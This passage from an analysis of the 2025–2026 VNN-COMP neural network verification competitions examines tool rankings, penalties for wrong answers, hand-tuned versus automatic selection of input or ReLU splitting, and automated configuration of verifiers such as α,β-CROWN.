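| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 16 | 22 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 15 | 24 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 15 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 58 |

nnenum's fall from sixth to eleventh looks dramatic, but it comes entirely from five new tools that finished above it. Among the seven tools that entered in both years, nnenum was sixth both times. NeuralSAT and CORA each lost one place to Vibecheck, the newcomer in second place, and one to a returning tool.

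NeuralSAT finished behind PyRAT because of penalties for wrong answers. It solved 963 safeNLP instances but gave 86 wrong answers, which reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. The same happened on SoundnessBench, which is designed to catch incorrect proofs. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT would have scored about 140 more points and finished third with roughly 1,866, ahead of PyRAT's 1,814. Most of the wrong answers on safeNLP were probably counterexamples that the organisers rejected, because the 86 wrong answers and NeuralSAT's 573 accepted counterexamples add up to 659, close to the 662 counterexamples that exist. Those rejections have nothing to do with how the tool splits.

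PyRAT finished 758 points ahead of CORA in 2026, and 606 of those points came from the 11 benchmarks where CORA has no result. Many of those benchmarks involve large image networks or operations other than ReLU. CORA's ranking is therefore weak evidence of how good its score rule is.

Tools can also score points for answers they have not proved. SobolBox, which only samples inputs, received full marks on LinearizeNN and TLLVerifyBench in 2026. In 2025, NNV had the top score on CIFAR-100 with 190 "holds" answers, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same 200 instances, so at least 19 of NNV's answers must conflict with a counterexample. The organisers also calculated the 2025 results with a small numerical tolerance for counterexamples, and under that rule NNV and nnenum swapped places.

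SuperSimple finished ninth in 2026 without splitting, ahead of several tools that do split. It solved 1,551 instances in the regular track, about half as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164. Solving those 1,551 instances therefore did not depend on the choice between input and ReLU splits.

### Whether setting the split by hand is legitimate

One argument for hand-set choices is that tuning lets teams show the maximum performance of their tools, as Brix and colleagues explain in their review. If a team knows that input splitting is much better on a five-input network, it should be free to use that knowledge. Requiring default settings would partly measure how well the developers chose those defaults.

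α,β-CROWN's settings for ACAS Xu and the image classifiers also fit the worst-case estimate and Wu and colleagues' experiments. A person who sets these options by hand may be applying a sound rule that nobody has bothered to program.

Users can't apply a rule that the developers haven't written down. According to the review, successful tools combine many modes and parameters, and choosing among them can be very hard without detailed knowledge of the tool. Practitioners with a new network have to choose for themselves, as the developers did for the competition, but usually with less experience and no set of similar problems to test on.

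Success on a tuned benchmark is also weak evidence for whatever rule the developers had in mind for choosing a split. A team that tries both kinds of split on every benchmark and keeps the better one would score well even if its choices followed no pattern. A later explanation based on input dimension might be correct, but the competition result wouldn't have tested it.

Verifiers that score near 100% on the ACAS Xu benchmark can do much worse on one that seems closely related. The isomorphic_acasxu benchmark, new in 2026, is based on the ACAS Xu networks, judging by its name. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, but Vibecheck solved 76%, down from 100% on the original benchmark, and CORA solved 64%, down from 99%. These drops don't show that either tool chose the wrong split, because the new properties may need different bounds or more computation.

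NeuralSAT is the best evidence that a verifier can do well without per-benchmark tuning. Its developers say it needs none, and it came second in 2025 with results on all 16 benchmarks. If that is accurate, an automatic choice can compete with hand-set ones across a wide range of problems. But nobody has published full competition runs of NeuralSAT with tuning or α,β-CROWN without it, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the benefit of tuning.

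### Automated configuration and algorithm selection

A program can also do the tuning. In automated algorithm configuration, it tries many combinations of settings on a set of training problems and keeps the one that performs best. Testing that combination on separate problems then shows whether it generalises. Algorithm selection instead chooses a method separately for each instance, for example with a model that predicts which method will be fastest. A portfolio runs several methods in parallel, so it needs no such prediction.

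König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, applied automated configuration to verifiers that use mixed-integer programming. The method builds a portfolio of solver configurations because one configuration rarely works best on every instance. The choice between input and ReLU splitting doesn't appear to have been among the options, since a mixed-integer solver's parameters may affect which ReLU it branches on but don't introduce input splits. The thesis mentions the many settings of α,β-CROWN only as a possible subject for later research.

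König also found that different verifiers were best on different types of instances. This supports combining methods in general but provides little evidence about input splits, because the thesis covers only local robustness, meaning small changes around a given input. In image problems these changes usually affect every pixel, and developers already agree that ReLU splits are better there.

α,β-CROWN had the best or equal best score on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks in the 2026 competition. This may not contradict the finding that no verifier dominates, because α,β-CROWN is a collection of methods and its developers choose among them for each benchmark. Its results could reflect different methods working best on different benchmarks, with the developers doing the selection that König wants to automate.

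Auto-Verify can build portfolios from several complete verifiers, including nnenum and α,β-CROWN. A portfolio may contain both kinds of split, but it selects between them only through the choice of verifier. Switching from nnenum to α,β-CROWN also changes the bounds, the hardware and almost everything else about the search, so the selection wouldn't show which kind of split was better.

α,β-CROWN is a more suitable subject because the same tool offers both kinds of split. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos on configuring it automatically, but they don't say whether the search included the option for input splitting. If it did, the result could still be a hand-set rule in a different form, with a computer choosing one setting per benchmark. To find a rule for new problems, the search would have to train on some benchmarks and be judged on others with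 different networks and input dimensions.

"First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)" proposed a category for tools that select among existing methods. This category would reward selection directly, but teams could still train their selectors on the benchmarks used in the final run. The 2025 and 2026 competitions had only the regular and extended tracks.

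A tool could make the choice less important by running input splitting and ReLU splitting side by side, with half its computing time for each. It would then need at most about twice as long as the better method alone. With the 116-second limit on ACAS Xu, it would lose only instances that take the better method more than 58 seconds, and slower proofs within the limit would still earn full points. This approach wouldn't help on problems that need both kinds of split in one search, and the two searches would have to share a graphics processor's memory. But it needs no threshold or knowledge of the benchmark, so it is a sensible baseline for judging selection rules.
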